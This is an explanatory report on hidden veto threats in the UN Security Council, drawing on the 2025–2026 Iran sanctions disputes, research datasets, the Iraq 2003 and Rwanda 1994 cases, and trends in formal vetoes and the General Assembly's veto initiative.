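The snapback restored the old rules without a vote, but members still had to make new decisions to run the system, and these were subject to the ordinary voting rules. Before the September 2025 votes, Security Council Report noted that China and Russia might challenge the committee's revival, obstruct the appointment of experts and delay the choice of a chair. They later did all three. In April 2026, according to Security Council Report, the two countries apparently also opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel of experts.

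In June, Liberia, an elected member, tried to bypass the committee by proposing that the Council ask the Secretary-General to set up temporary reporting by the Secretariat while the legal argument continued. This could have restored some oversight without either side conceding, but China or Russia could veto the request if it took the form of a substantive resolution.

### The referral of September 2026

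On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council again. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The underlying finding of non-compliance dates from 12 June 2025, as The Straits Times reports in a Reuters account. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates it to June 2026. That month the Board passed a different resolution, in which it told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

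The 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed for several years to explain. The newer complaint is that Iran won't let inspectors into the facilities that Israel and the United States bombed. Iran's ambassador to the agency said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The attacks may excuse some delay, but they don't explain the earlier traces.

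Few observers expected the Council to act. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia's ambassador said at a Council meeting the next day that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

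An explicit threat like this would normally be good evidence of a hidden veto if no sanctions draft followed, but here it's ambiguous because the Western members believe the old sanctions are already in force and have little reason to ask for new ones. They needed a resolution only for the panel of experts. The revived committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, but the panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September.

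The United States put forward its draft to renew that mandate even though diplomats expected China and Russia to veto it, which they did on 17 September. The vetoes had little immediate practical effect because the panel had no members, but they removed the legal basis for appointing any.

### Implementation in late 2026

The United Kingdom told the General Assembly on 1 October that the Panel of Experts would no longer operate but that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). Governments can still freeze assets and stop cargoes under their own laws, but they have no UN experts to investigate violations, and the committee can't add a name to its sanctions list without the consent of China and Russia.

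In the same debate, the United States said it would promote an independent, multinational panel outside the UN to monitor compliance. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, also accused Russia of sending fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. A UN panel could have investigated that claim and reported its findings to all fifteen Council members.

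The American plan has a precedent. After Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. Such a group can publish evidence without the consent of any Council member. But it has no UN mandate, so other states have no duty to answer its questions, and those it accuses can dismiss it as partisan.

The inspections haven't resumed either. On 18 November, Russia's delegation in Vienna read out a joint statement with China and Iran, according to Head Topics' Persian-language report *ایران، روسیه و چین*. The three governments said inspectors could return to Iran's nuclear facilities only once military attacks and threats of further attacks had stopped completely. Iran also wanted convincing guarantees that they wouldn't start again.

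## Can hidden vetoes be counted?

Nobody has counted hidden vetoes, and the available data on the Security Council isn't enough to do so. Researchers have good records of meetings, votes and resolutions, but a hidden veto usually takes effect before there is anything official to record. Interviews, leaks and archives reveal some individual cases. Even then, it is often unclear whether the text would have failed without the veto.

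### Nahory's guess

Nahory wrote in 2004 that it was impossible to count hidden vetoes because members make their threats informally, but she guessed that they "must add up to many hundreds". She didn't explain how she reached this figure, but she suggested using formal vetoes as an indicator. By her count, permanent members had cast 216 since 1946.

The guess of three hundred hidden vetoes over 58 years is plausible, since it works out to about five a year, or 1.4 for every formal veto. But formal vetoes are a poor indicator of how many hidden ones there were. Nahory herself argues that permanent members kept applying pressure in private after the Cold War, when formal vetoes became rare. If she is right, formal vetoes fell without a matching fall in hidden ones.

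Her figures allow a rough check. Permanent members cast 199 vetoes from 1946 to 1989, about 4.5 a year, and 17 from January 1990 to March 2004. At the earlier rate, they would have cast about 64 in the second period, 47 more than they did. Even if a hidden veto replaced each of those 47, the drop in public vetoes would not account for most of the "many hundreds."

The drop also has simpler explanations. Security Council Report describes the 1990s as a time of relative harmony among the permanent members, who may have had less to veto. The Soviet Union also used 37 of its 96 Cold War vetoes to keep states from joining the UN, and disputes over membership had largely ended by 1990.

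### What the datasets record

Political scientists have built several datasets on the Council. In *Action or inaction*, Allen and Yuen (2020) recorded what the Council did on each agenda item, day by day, from 1994 to 2013. They started from the UN's annual list of matters before the Council and counted public meetings, private consultations, resolutions, presidential statements and vetoes. Researchers can use these data to find subjects that members often discussed in private without adopting anything.

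Those subjects are a sensible place to look for hidden vetoes, but the data don't show what anyone said in the consultations or whether a draft existed. They also leave out conflicts that never reached the agenda, such as Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009.

The *Collective Security Dataset 1990-2020* has 6,123 cases, each a formal meeting (a few meetings that adopted several resolutions count more than once). Its 122 variables include whether a draft failed because of a veto or because it lacked nine votes. A study of hidden vetoes would need this distinction, but the dataset makes it only for drafts that members voted on. Frederking left out informal consultations, according to his guide to an earlier version, *Collective Security Dataset* (2017). He included private meetings because they have official numbers, but he could code little about them without minutes.

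The same dataset has a category called "shame on you" resolutions, which accuse someone of breaking a rule but authorise no enforcement. A resolution could end up in this category through dilution, if its sponsors removed sanctions to avoid a veto, or because they never wanted sanctions. The final text would look the same in both cases.

Other researchers have studied who writes the drafts. *Introducing the UNSCRA dataset* (Knapp, 2025) describes data on the sponsors of 2,179 drafts that members tabled between 1990 and 2023, and on the lead negotiators from 2008 onward. Knapp told the UK Parliament that her data include drafts that failed because they were vetoed or got too few votes (*Written evidence submitted by Andrea Knapp (UKU0001)*). *Dynamics of Co-Sponsorship across Member Categories in the United Nations Security Council* (Helou and Hosli, 2026) covers sponsorship between 2009 and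 2023.

The Council adopted about 2,075 resolutions between 1990 and 2023, judging by their numbering. If Knapp's data include all of them, about 100 of her 2,179 drafts, or roughly 5 percent, failed. Sponsors usually submit a draft only after they have dealt with the objections or decided to ignore them, so this low failure rate doesn't show that permanent members seldom block proposals.

Two other collections are useful mainly for studying successful texts. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2025) contains 41,169 individual votes but leaves out every draft that failed, so it doesn't even show formal vetoes. *Words of Power* contains the text of every resolution from 1946 to January 2024, along with drafts and meeting records. But an official draft is normally close to the final text, because sponsors make most of their concessions in earlier versions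 that they send by email.

| Dataset | Period | Size | When a proposal first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Yuen | 1994–2013 | Daily counts for every agenda item | When its subject is on the agenda, though its text remains unseen |
| *Collective Security Dataset 1990-2020* | 1990–2020 | 6,123 cases | At a formal meeting |
| Knapp | 1990–2023 | 2,179 drafts | When a member tables it |
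| Dag Hammarskjöld Library | 1946–November 2025 | 41,169 votes | When the Council adopts it |

No published dataset of withdrawn drafts appears to exist. Building one would be hard because sponsors never officially circulated many of these drafts, and the ones they did circulate would be a biased sample.

### Looking for what is missing

Hidden vetoes might still leave a statistical trace if the Council avoids subjects on which permanent members disagree. Allen and Yuen (2022), in *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*, reasoned that the Council has limited time for meetings, so its president will avoid subjects that would end in a veto. Their tests support this. A meeting was much less likely when the permanent members' preferences were further apart or when the subject intruded on a permanent member's own region. Subjects that mattered to the president were more likely to get a meeting.

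This is better evidence of self-censorship than an ambassador's general complaint, because it covers many subjects and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But a missing meeting doesn't show that a resolution was lost, since the members might have met and adopted nothing, or found that only six of them wanted to act. The result also depends on controlling for everything else that makes the Council more likely to take up a subject, such as the number of people killed. *Selective attention* (2022), another study of why the Council takes up some conflicts and ignores others, describes the combined evidence on this question as inconclusive.

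Dilution leaves even less evidence. In 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1674, which endorsed states' responsibility to protect people from atrocities. China and Russia had serious misgivings. Allen and Yuen believe that the two countries accepted the text because it limited what the Council could do and required Council approval for any action. They present this as a successful compromise reached in private. A researcher counting hidden vetoes might record the same limits as dilution. To decide which it was, the researcher would need to know whether China or Russia had threatened to vote no, and what the sponsors would otherwise have written.

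A unanimous vote doesn't show whether there was a hidden veto. A text may get fifteen votes because every member liked it from the start, or because its sponsors removed whatever one member disliked. Scherzinger observes in *One Theme to Unite them all* that researchers know surprisingly little about how the Council achieves unanimity.

### Speeches, interviews and leaks

Public speeches are much easier to obtain than drafts. *The UN Security Council debates 1995-2017* (Schoenfeld, Eckhard and colleagues, 2019) collected 65,393 speeches. A later collection, *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025), has over 100,000 speeches from public meetings between 1946 and 2024.

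Researchers can search these for admissions, as when a delegate regrets that a stronger text was impossible. They can also compare speeches with resolutions. *Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (2026) uses 15,000 speeches on humanitarian emergencies from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how much each state influenced the Council's texts. The method converts each speech and resolution into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates their cosine similarity:

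similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. In a simplified version that counts only two words, suppose a delegate mentions "ceasefire" three times and "sanctions" four times, and a resolution mentions them four and three times. The similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If the sponsors remove the sanctions, leaving a resolution that mentions only "ceasefire", five times, the similarity falls to 15 / (5 × 5), or 0.6.

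The study found that influence differed widely between states and subjects, including among the permanent members. It also found tentative evidence that elected members had gained influence. But a state's speeches can resemble a resolution because the state threatened a veto, persuaded the others, wrote the draft or agreed with everyone else. Speeches are also prepared statements, often given after members have settled the text. And if a hidden veto prevents a meeting, there are no speeches to compare.

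Interviews can provide evidence about texts that nobody wrote. *Twin diplomacy* (Knapp, 2025) combines data on 300 drafts about humanitarian emergencies with 74 interviews of UN diplomats. Knapp asked the diplomats how they had chosen subjects and partners, and why they had written nothing if that was the case. The online appendix lists eight categories of reasons for not drafting. One is concern about opposition or a veto, and others include a short term on the Council, a lack of capacity and a preference for supporting roles.

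The number of diplomats who mentioned a veto wouldn't be a count of hidden vetoes, because several might remember the same abandoned draft and one might remember more than one. Some had served in New York as long ago as 1999, so they may also misremember what happened. A former ambassador who achieved little may find it easier to blame a permanent member than a small staff.

Knapp also found tentative evidence that drafts by more diverse groups of sponsors were more likely to pass and were rarely vetoed. Her method can't rule out that diverse groups drop risky drafts earlier, because drafts dropped early don't enter the data.

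Leaked or declassified diplomatic cables, the messages that a mission sends to its capital, record the negotiation more directly. A diplomat who has just heard a veto threat has good reason to report it accurately and to name the person who made it. But each cable describes the conversation from one side, and cables are available for only some governments and years.

### An example with 100 proposals

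An invented example shows how much the voting record can miss. Suppose that Council members consider proposing 100 resolutions over several years, all of which would have nine votes:

| What happens | Number | Voting record | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects and the text passes | 60 | Adopted | None |
| The would-be sponsor expects a veto and never writes a draft | 15 | Nothing | Stopped |
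| The sponsor writes a draft, then drops it | 10 | Nothing | Stopped |
| The sponsor weakens the draft and it passes | 10 | Adopted | Weakened |
| The sponsor calls a vote and a permanent member vetoes the text | 5 | Vetoed | Stopped |

Suppose states make 100 proposals and the Council votes on 75 of them. Formal vetoes defeat five, or 6.7 percent of those put to a vote. The threat of a veto stops the other 25 before a vote and weakens ten more. The veto therefore affects 40 percent of all the proposals, and there are seven hidden vetoes for every formal one.

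Someone who had only the voting record could not work back to these figures. Let *N* be the number of proposals that sponsors never drafted or dropped, and *W* the number that they weakened before adoption. The share of proposals affected by the veto is then

(*N* + *W* + 5) / (75 + *N*).

In the example, *N* is 25 and *W* is 10, so the share is 40 percent. If both were zero, it would be 6.7 percent. If *N* were 75 and *W* were 35, it would be 77 percent. The voting record would be the same in all three cases, with 70 resolutions adopted and five drafts vetoed. *W* can't exceed 70, since sponsors can't have weakened more texts than the Council adopted, but *N* has no upper limit.

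The record can also change while the permanent members' influence stays the same. Suppose the sponsors of the ten dropped drafts put them to a vote, and permanent members veto them all. There are now 15 vetoes in 85 votes, and the failure rate rises to 17.6 percent, even though the veto still stops 30 proposals.

Hidden vetoes make trends in formal vetoes hard to interpret. Security Council Report counted 36 vetoes on 30 drafts between 1990 and 2014, then 47 vetoes on 37 drafts in the next ten years. The permanent members may have blocked more proposals in the second period, sponsors may have become less willing to drop a proposal without a vote, or both.

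The example assumes that every proposal had nine votes. The hardest problem in practice is that researchers often don't know how the other members would have voted.

### The Iraq draft of March 2003

In February 2003 Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a resolution stating that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity to disarm. In March they revised it to give Iraq until the 17th. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said on television that France would vote no "whatever the circumstances". A week later the sponsors announced they would not call a vote, and the invasion began within days.

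This looks like an easy case to count. France made its threat publicly, the text of the draft is available, and the sponsors gave up. British ministers also blamed France at the time.

But the draft may have lacked nine votes. Bulgaria supported the three sponsors, while China, France, Germany, Russia and Syria opposed them. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan were uncommitted. The sponsors needed five of these six and had not secured them after about three weeks of intense lobbying. Chirac said in the same interview that he didn't expect the draft to get nine votes, in which case a French no would not have been a veto. The United Kingdom's official inquiry into the war, which reported in 2016 after reading government papers, also concluded that there was no majority for military action.

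The two explanations are hard to separate because a veto threat can reduce the number of votes for a draft. Supporting the war was unpopular in Chile and Mexico, for example, and their governments had less reason to defy public opinion for a draft that France would defeat anyway. Without the threat, some of the six might have voted yes. Or they might never have intended to support the draft and been relieved to have an excuse.

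Russia, another permanent member, had also said that it would oppose the draft. Even if France had abstained and the sponsors had found nine votes, Russia could have vetoed it. Researchers counting stopped drafts would record one case, but if they counted by country, they would have to choose between France and Russia, or include both and risk counting the same failure twice.

Britain and France disagreed even about what the French threat meant. British ministers took Chirac to mean that France would veto any resolution that might lead to war. French officials replied that he was describing the situation that evening, while inspectors were still working in Iraq. If governments can disagree about a statement made on national television, a private remark between two ambassadors will be harder to classify.

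The draft is also missing from *Twin diplomacy*, although the study covers Iraq in 2003 and the draft had three sponsors. The Council unanimously adopted the first text on Iraq that the study lists for that year. The study is about drafts with a voting result, so the omission isn't an error, but it shows that even a famous withdrawal can be missing from data on the Council.

The estimate can change a great deal depending on how members would have voted. In the example of 100 proposals, six of the 15 undrafted texts and four of the ten dropped ones might have fallen short of nine votes anyway. Elected members might also have insisted on the same changes in four of the ten diluted texts. The number of hidden vetoes would then fall from 35 to 21, with no change in the permanent members' behaviour.

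### Rwanda in 1994

Archives can reveal what members said in closed consultations, but usually only after many years. In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda began killing moderate Hutus and members of the Tutsi minority. About 800,000 people died in roughly three months. The UN had around 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously, in resolution 912, to reduce the force to 270.

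Nobody cast a veto, but Nahory argues that hidden vetoes by France and the United States prevented the Council from acting, and that the two countries also blocked it from calling the killings genocide.

Documents made public later support part of this account. In 2001, the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published declassified American papers. They include a cable of 15 April 1994 in which the State Department told its mission in New York to seek the peacekeepers' complete withdrawal and to make clear that the United States firmly opposed keeping them there. In the following days, the United States accepted a small remaining force. The journalist Linda Melvern had obtained a leaked account of the Council's consultations, which she used in a book in 2000. It showed that the British ambassador had also argued against reinforcing the peacekeepers.

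These records make three things visible that the unanimous vote had hidden:

- In mid-April Nigeria had circulated a draft on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members to strengthen the force. It never came to a vote.
- The United States had opposed keeping the force before the Council considered reducing it.
- The United Kingdom, which Nahory doesn't mention in this case, had argued for a smaller force as well.

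The American cable is strong evidence of signalled opposition, but weaker evidence that a veto was decisive. Belgium, which wasn't on the Council and had no vote, had withdrawn its soldiers after Rwandan troops killed ten of them, and had urged others to leave. Few governments were offering replacements, so even a resolution to reinforce the mission might have produced no soldiers for weeks. Nigeria itself voted to reduce the mission. An independent UN inquiry in 1999 blamed a lack of resources and political will across the organisation, including in the Secretariat, which had not passed on important warnings to the Council.

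The dispute over the word "genocide" is similarly complicated. New Zealand, which held the presidency in April, proposed a statement that used the word. The United States and the United Kingdom resisted, and on 30 April the Council issued a presidential statement that used the legal definition of genocide without the word itself. But any of the fifteen members could have blocked a presidential statement, including Rwanda, whose seat was still held by a representative of the government responsible for the killings. The Council referred to "acts of genocide" in resolution 925 on 8 June, after most of the victims had been killed. Nahory's claim that the Council could not adopt a resolution containing the word is therefore true only of the first two months.

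The archives have changed what historians can say about Rwanda, but they can't be used to count hidden vetoes in general. Governments commonly keep diplomatic papers closed for decades and release them unevenly. American, British and New Zealand records on the Council are far more accessible than Chinese or Russian ones, so a count drawn from archives would be highest for the governments that disclose the most. Rwanda also received unusual attention because so many people died, but nobody is likely to search several countries' archives for a paragraph dropped from a sanctions resolution.

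### The proposal to document threats

Collecting the evidence while diplomats still remember it would avoid some of these problems. In March 2026 Security Council Report proposed that an impartial think tank or academic institution document veto threats as systematically as possible. The researchers would stay in regular contact with Council members and ask the same questions about each case:

- Did anyone write a draft, and what did it contain?
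- If nobody did, is there any indication of what the text would have covered?
- Which permanent member or members threatened a veto?
- If the threat was explicit, did the member make it in a closed Council meeting, in a bilateral conversation or in some other way?
- If it was implicit, what exactly did the member communicate?

Security Council Report expects the answers to conflict. A sponsor might believe that a permanent member's delegate implied a veto, while that member denies it. The researchers would explain each disagreement instead of forcing a yes-or-no answer.

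No institution appears to have begun this work. A project could start by coding the organisation's own reporting, which already contains answers to several of the questions for recent drafts, including those on Yemen and the Strait of Hormuz. Persuading diplomats to discuss negotiations in which their governments are still involved would be harder. Permanent members may stop confiding in an elected member that reveals who made a private threat. They would also have reason to deny making threats, while sponsors might exaggerate them to explain a failure to audiences at home.

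The questions would also need to cover whether the text had nine votes, which is the main uncertainty about the Iraq draft. Researchers could ask each member privately how it had intended to vote. They would also need to compare the versions from before and after the threat to see what changed, and find out who else had asked for the same change. To find self-censorship, they could regularly ask elected members which texts they had abandoned and why.

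Finally, the researchers would need to follow proposals that met no opposition. Otherwise, they could report how many threats they had found, but not what share of proposals permanent members block. In the 100-proposal example, they would find some of the 35 hidden vetoes but could not calculate the 40 percent.

### What range the evidence allows

A strict count would include only texts that sponsors dropped or changed after someone reported an explicit veto threat. At least four resolutions since 2005 meet this test:

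| Resolution | Member that threatened a veto | What the threat obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Darfur referral to the International Criminal Court, 2005 | United States | An exemption for nationals of most states outside the court |
| North Korean missile tests, 2006 | China | No reference to Chapter VII |
| Sexual violence in conflict, 2019 | United States | No provisions on sexual and reproductive health care |
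| Yemen ceasefire, 2018 | United States | Less humanitarian language and no paragraph on accountability |

Four is a minimum based on well-known cases, and a search of press reports would find more. Counting cases in which a member only signalled its opposition would add resolution 1539 and the abandoned draft on mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A fuller count relies more on inferring what a member meant or what a sponsor expected. There is no defensible maximum, because nobody knows how many texts diplomats considered but never wrote. An estimate of "many hundreds" since 1946 fits the evidence, but so would a figure several times higher or lower.

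The evidence supports firmer claims about particular negotiations than about totals. It reasonably supports the claims that a veto threat weakened the 2006 resolution on North Korea and that disagreement among permanent members makes a Council meeting less likely, but it doesn't support a ratio of hidden to formal vetoes or the claim that hidden vetoes have become more common.

Nobody can rank the permanent members by how often they use hidden vetoes. The United States made three of the four threats in the table, but journalists in New York may learn about American threats more easily than Chinese ones. The penholder system biases the record the other way. When France, the United Kingdom or the United States drafts a resolution, it can leave out what it dislikes without threatening anyone. China and Russia more often have to object to someone else's text, which gives other diplomats something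 to report.

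## When do sponsors force a recorded veto instead of dropping the draft?

A permanent member can cast a formal veto only if a sponsor puts a draft to the vote. The official count of vetoes therefore depends on which drafts sponsors are willing to see defeated in public, as well as on what permanent members oppose.

Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard manual on the Council's procedure, argue that sponsors now often call votes they know they will lose. *As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes to highlight their differences* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) reports that permanent members vetoed 14 drafts from 2000 to 2009, and one other draft fell short of nine votes. From 2010 to early 2019, permanent members vetoed 20 drafts, and nine others fell short. *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (SCProcedure, 2025), a table on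 Sievers and Daws's website, lists ten drafts that fell short in the second period instead of nine.

### The trend through October 2026

The table extends these figures, using SCProcedure's list of vetoes and the votes of 2025 and 2026. It leaves out three vetoed amendments.

| Period | Vetoed drafts | On Syria | On Israel and the Palestinians | On other subjects | Drafts short of nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
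| 2000–2009 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2010–2019 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| January 2020–October 2026 | 25 | 4 | 8 | 13 | At least 18 |

The number of vetoed drafts rose in the 2010s only because of the war in Syria. Without it, the number would have fallen from 14 to eight. Since 2020 permanent members have vetoed drafts on a wider range of subjects, including North Korea, Mali, Sudan and weapons in outer space. The 13 drafts in the "other" column outnumber those of the previous two decades combined, although one of them, on Palestinian membership of the UN, is closely related to the Gaza war.

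Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report. They vetoed two drafts and two amendments in 2025, and three drafts in the first ten months of 2026.

Published veto totals can mislead because some count vetoed drafts and others count each member's veto. In *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing drafts reveal an increasingly divided Security Council*, Sievers and Daws (2025) give 31 vetoes for the 2010s and 21 for the 2020s up to January 2025. The 2010s figure counts China and Russia separately when both vetoed a draft, while the 2020s figure matches the number of drafts vetoed. Counting each member's veto brings the 2020s total to 26 by January 2025 and 35 by October 2026, already more than the 2010s total.

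Since 2010, 30 drafts have failed because they fell short of nine votes. Russia wrote or co-wrote at least 23 of them, usually as rivals to texts it opposed. These drafts are good evidence that Russia doesn't mind losing a vote, but we can learn little from them about other sponsors.

### What a lost vote is worth

According to Sievers and Daws, sponsors now put forward drafts that fail because they see political value in displaying the disagreement, not because they miscounted votes or other members hid their intentions. This fits many cases but is too sweeping, since Bahrain's supporters hoped that China and Russia would abstain on the Strait of Hormuz draft in April 2026.

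On 28 February 2019 the Council voted on two drafts about Venezuela, and members expected both to fail. The American draft got exactly nine votes, and China and Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft got four. The American representative said the vote showed that a clear majority of the Council supported his government's position. The British representative said the American draft had needed a veto to stop it, while the Russian one had failed for lack of votes. If one of the American draft's nine supporters had abstained, it would have failed without a veto, and neither representative could have made this argument.

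Russia's representative complained that the United States had put forward a draft it knew would fail so that it could "point a finger" at those who blocked it. Indonesia abstained on both drafts and blamed both sponsors for making little effort to reach consensus. It called the result "a collective failure" by all fifteen members.

Governments that object to votes held for show, on drafts sure to fail, do not seem to object when they are the sponsors. In October 2023, the United States accused Russia of bringing a last-minute "bad faith" draft on Gaza, without consulting anyone, to "score political points" (UPI, 2023). China and Russia vetoed the American draft that day, and the Russian draft failed with four votes.

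Sometimes a recorded veto is one step in a negotiation. For several years the Council authorised the UN to bring aid into Syria without the Syrian government's consent, and each authorisation had an expiry date. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) shows what happened at three renewals:

- In July 2020 China and Russia vetoed two drafts by Belgium and Germany within four days. The Council adopted a third on 11 July, which kept one border crossing open instead of two.
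- In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft by Ireland and Norway. Four days later the Council adopted a compromise by the same sponsors.
- In July 2023 Russia vetoed a draft by Brazil and Switzerland, and no resolution followed.

The first of these ended much like an ordinary case of dilution, with a weaker text that the objecting members let pass. The sponsors called votes along the way, which added two drafts to the formal count even though there was only one disagreement.

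A sponsor may also provoke a veto by asking for more than before. Council members had long treated the yearly renewal of the UN mission in Western Sahara as routine, according to Arab News' *Russia vetos US-drafted resolution on Western Sahara*. In October 2026 the United States proposed to close the mission by the end of April 2027 and to declare autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution. Russia offered a plain one-year extension. Both drafts failed the day before the mission's mandate was due to expire, the Associated Press reported. The United States could probably have avoided the veto by accepting another renewal, but it would have given up the changes it wanted.

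### The Gaza drafts of June and September 2025

By the spring of 2025 the United States had vetoed four drafts on the Gaza war. The ten elected members, with Slovenia in a leading role, still brought another to a vote on 4 June. The draft demanded an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire, the release of all hostages and an end to restrictions on aid. Before the vote, the American representative, Dorothy Shea, said the draft would undermine ceasefire talks and embolden Hamas, according to TRT World. Fourteen members voted yes and the United States vetoed it. On 18 September the elected members put a text with the same main demands to a vote, with the same result.

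In June, the sponsors still had some reason to think the United States might abstain, as it had in March 2024 on resolution 2728, their earlier ceasefire text. The June vote was also the Council's first on a Gaza ceasefire since President Donald Trump had returned to office in January, so no one had seen how his administration would vote on one. By September, the sponsors had little reason left to think the United States might abstain.

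The record of support was a more durable reason. SCProcedure's list shows how the votes on the American-vetoed drafts changed:

| Vote | In favour | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | 12 | Russia, United Kingdom |
| 8 December 2023 | 13 | United Kingdom |
| 20 February 2024 | 13 | United Kingdom |
| 20 November 2024 | 14 | None |
| 4 June 2025 | 14 | None |
| 18 September 2025 | 14 | None |

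The United Kingdom moved from abstaining to voting yes, which left the United States alone. Dropping these drafts would have left the sponsors with no public record of this change. Each further vote made it harder for the United States to describe the Council as divided.

The elected members had little to gain from a weaker text either. The United States objected that the drafts didn't condemn Hamas, and the sponsors could have added a condemnation. But the United States also argued that demanding a ceasefire would damage the negotiations. A draft that met both objections might have lost the ceasefire demand, which was central to it, and perhaps the votes of members such as Algeria and Pakistan. As in the earlier example, a recorded veto was worth more to the sponsors than a diluted text.

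Pressure from outside the Council probably mattered too. The day before the June vote, the Palestinian ambassador urged members to act and told them that history would judge them. The September vote came six days after 142 states in the General Assembly endorsed a declaration calling for an end to the war. Elected members answer to governments and regional groups that wanted the Council to act, and a failed vote was easier to explain to them than no vote.

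Morgan Ortagus, who cast the American veto in September, told the Council that members had ignored a clear American warning and chosen a "performative action" that was "designed to draw a veto", according to JNS's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding ceasefire, unrestricted aid into Gaza* (2025). After the June vote, Slovenia's ambassador, Samuel Žbogar, had said, "It was never our intention to provoke a veto."

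The two statements are about different drafts, so Žbogar's denial doesn't settle the charge about September. By then the sponsors must have expected a veto and had reasons to value one, but that doesn't show they chose the wording to cause it. The United States would need to point to a compromise it had offered and they had refused, or to a clause that served only to provoke. Ortagus listed what the text left out, but in the remarks JNS quoted she described a warning that it was unacceptable, not an offer to accept different wording. Fourteen governments had also supported the draft's demands for months.

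### How the veto initiative works

Sponsors of a vetoed draft can now count on a second hearing. Under the veto initiative, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022, a formal veto sets off the following steps:

1. The Assembly's president must convene a formal meeting within ten working days, on the situation the draft was about.
2. The Assembly invites the Council to send it a special report at least 72 hours beforehand.
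3. The member that cast the veto may speak first. It doesn't have to explain itself, though in every debate through 2025 the vetoing members chose to speak.

The Assembly doesn't have to hold a debate on a veto if it is already dealing with the same situation in an emergency special session. This procedure, which dates from 1950, lets the Assembly recommend action when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. There were two Gaza vetoes in 2025. The Assembly dealt with the June veto in an emergency session that it first opened in 1997, and it held a veto debate on the September one on 1 October.

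United Nations University counted 20 occasions on which permanent members used the veto between the initiative's adoption and August 2026. Fourteen led to a veto debate and six to an emergency session. A fifteenth debate, about the Chinese and Russian vetoes on the Iran sanctions experts, followed on 1 October 2026 (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). That was the last of the ten working days allowed.

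The Assembly can't overturn a veto, and it adopted no resolution in any of the first fourteen debates. It has done more in emergency sessions. In December 2024, a few weeks after the American veto in November, it demanded an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire in Gaza. But such resolutions are only recommendations.

A hidden veto triggers none of this because the initiative applies to "the casting of a veto". No permanent member casts one if a sponsor drops a draft or weakens it until it passes, or if the draft gets fewer than nine votes in favor. In December 2014 a Jordanian draft on Palestinian statehood received eight, so the American vote against it wasn't a veto. Under today's rules, a permanent member facing a close vote could avoid a debate by persuading one more member to abstain. Any state can still ask the Assembly to discuss a subject the Council hasn't acted on, but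 the debate isn't automatic.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States all co-sponsored the initiative. Security Council Report suggests several reasons: Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and vetoed a draft about it, France and the United Kingdom had cast no vetoes since 1989, and many American vetoes concerned Israel, which the Assembly already discussed often. The initiative therefore placed little new burden on these three countries, and it did not apply to any opposition they expressed in private.

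### Has the initiative changed anyone's behaviour?

The initiative could raise or lower the number of formal vetoes. A sponsor has more to gain from a veto if it knows a debate will follow, so it may accept a higher risk of one. A permanent member that dislikes the publicity has a reason to object earlier, offer a compromise or, as the initiative's supporters hope, abstain. If both sides respond, the number of vetoes might hardly change while sponsors drop more drafts in private.

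Comparing veto counts from before and after April 2022 doesn't resolve this. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace and security* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 17 drafts and three amendments that permanent members vetoed between April 2022 and September 2025. They vetoed three more drafts in 2026, which makes 20 drafts in 54 months, compared with 14 in the 54 months before May 2022.

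| Vetoed drafts | November 2017–April 2022 | May 2022–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14 | 20 |
| Without Israel and the Palestinians | 12 | 12 |
| Without Syria as well | 5 | 10 |

The overall rise disappears if the Gaza war is excluded, but excluding Syria as well leaves a doubling. Wars changed the figures so much that any effect of the initiative would be hard to see.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Syrian aid in July 2022, and the Council adopted a compromise on 12 July, nine days before the Assembly debated the veto. Denmark told the Assembly that the "collective voice of conscience" of the elected members may have helped produce the compromise. The prospect of a debate might have encouraged Russia to settle, but the expiry of the aid mandate is a simpler explanation.

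The prospect of an Assembly debate does not always lead sponsors to force a veto. The draft on mines in the Strait of Hormuz had wide support, and the Assembly had debated the earlier Hormuz veto only weeks before. The draft's sponsors could have secured another debate by forcing a veto, but that was evidently not enough to keep them from dropping it.

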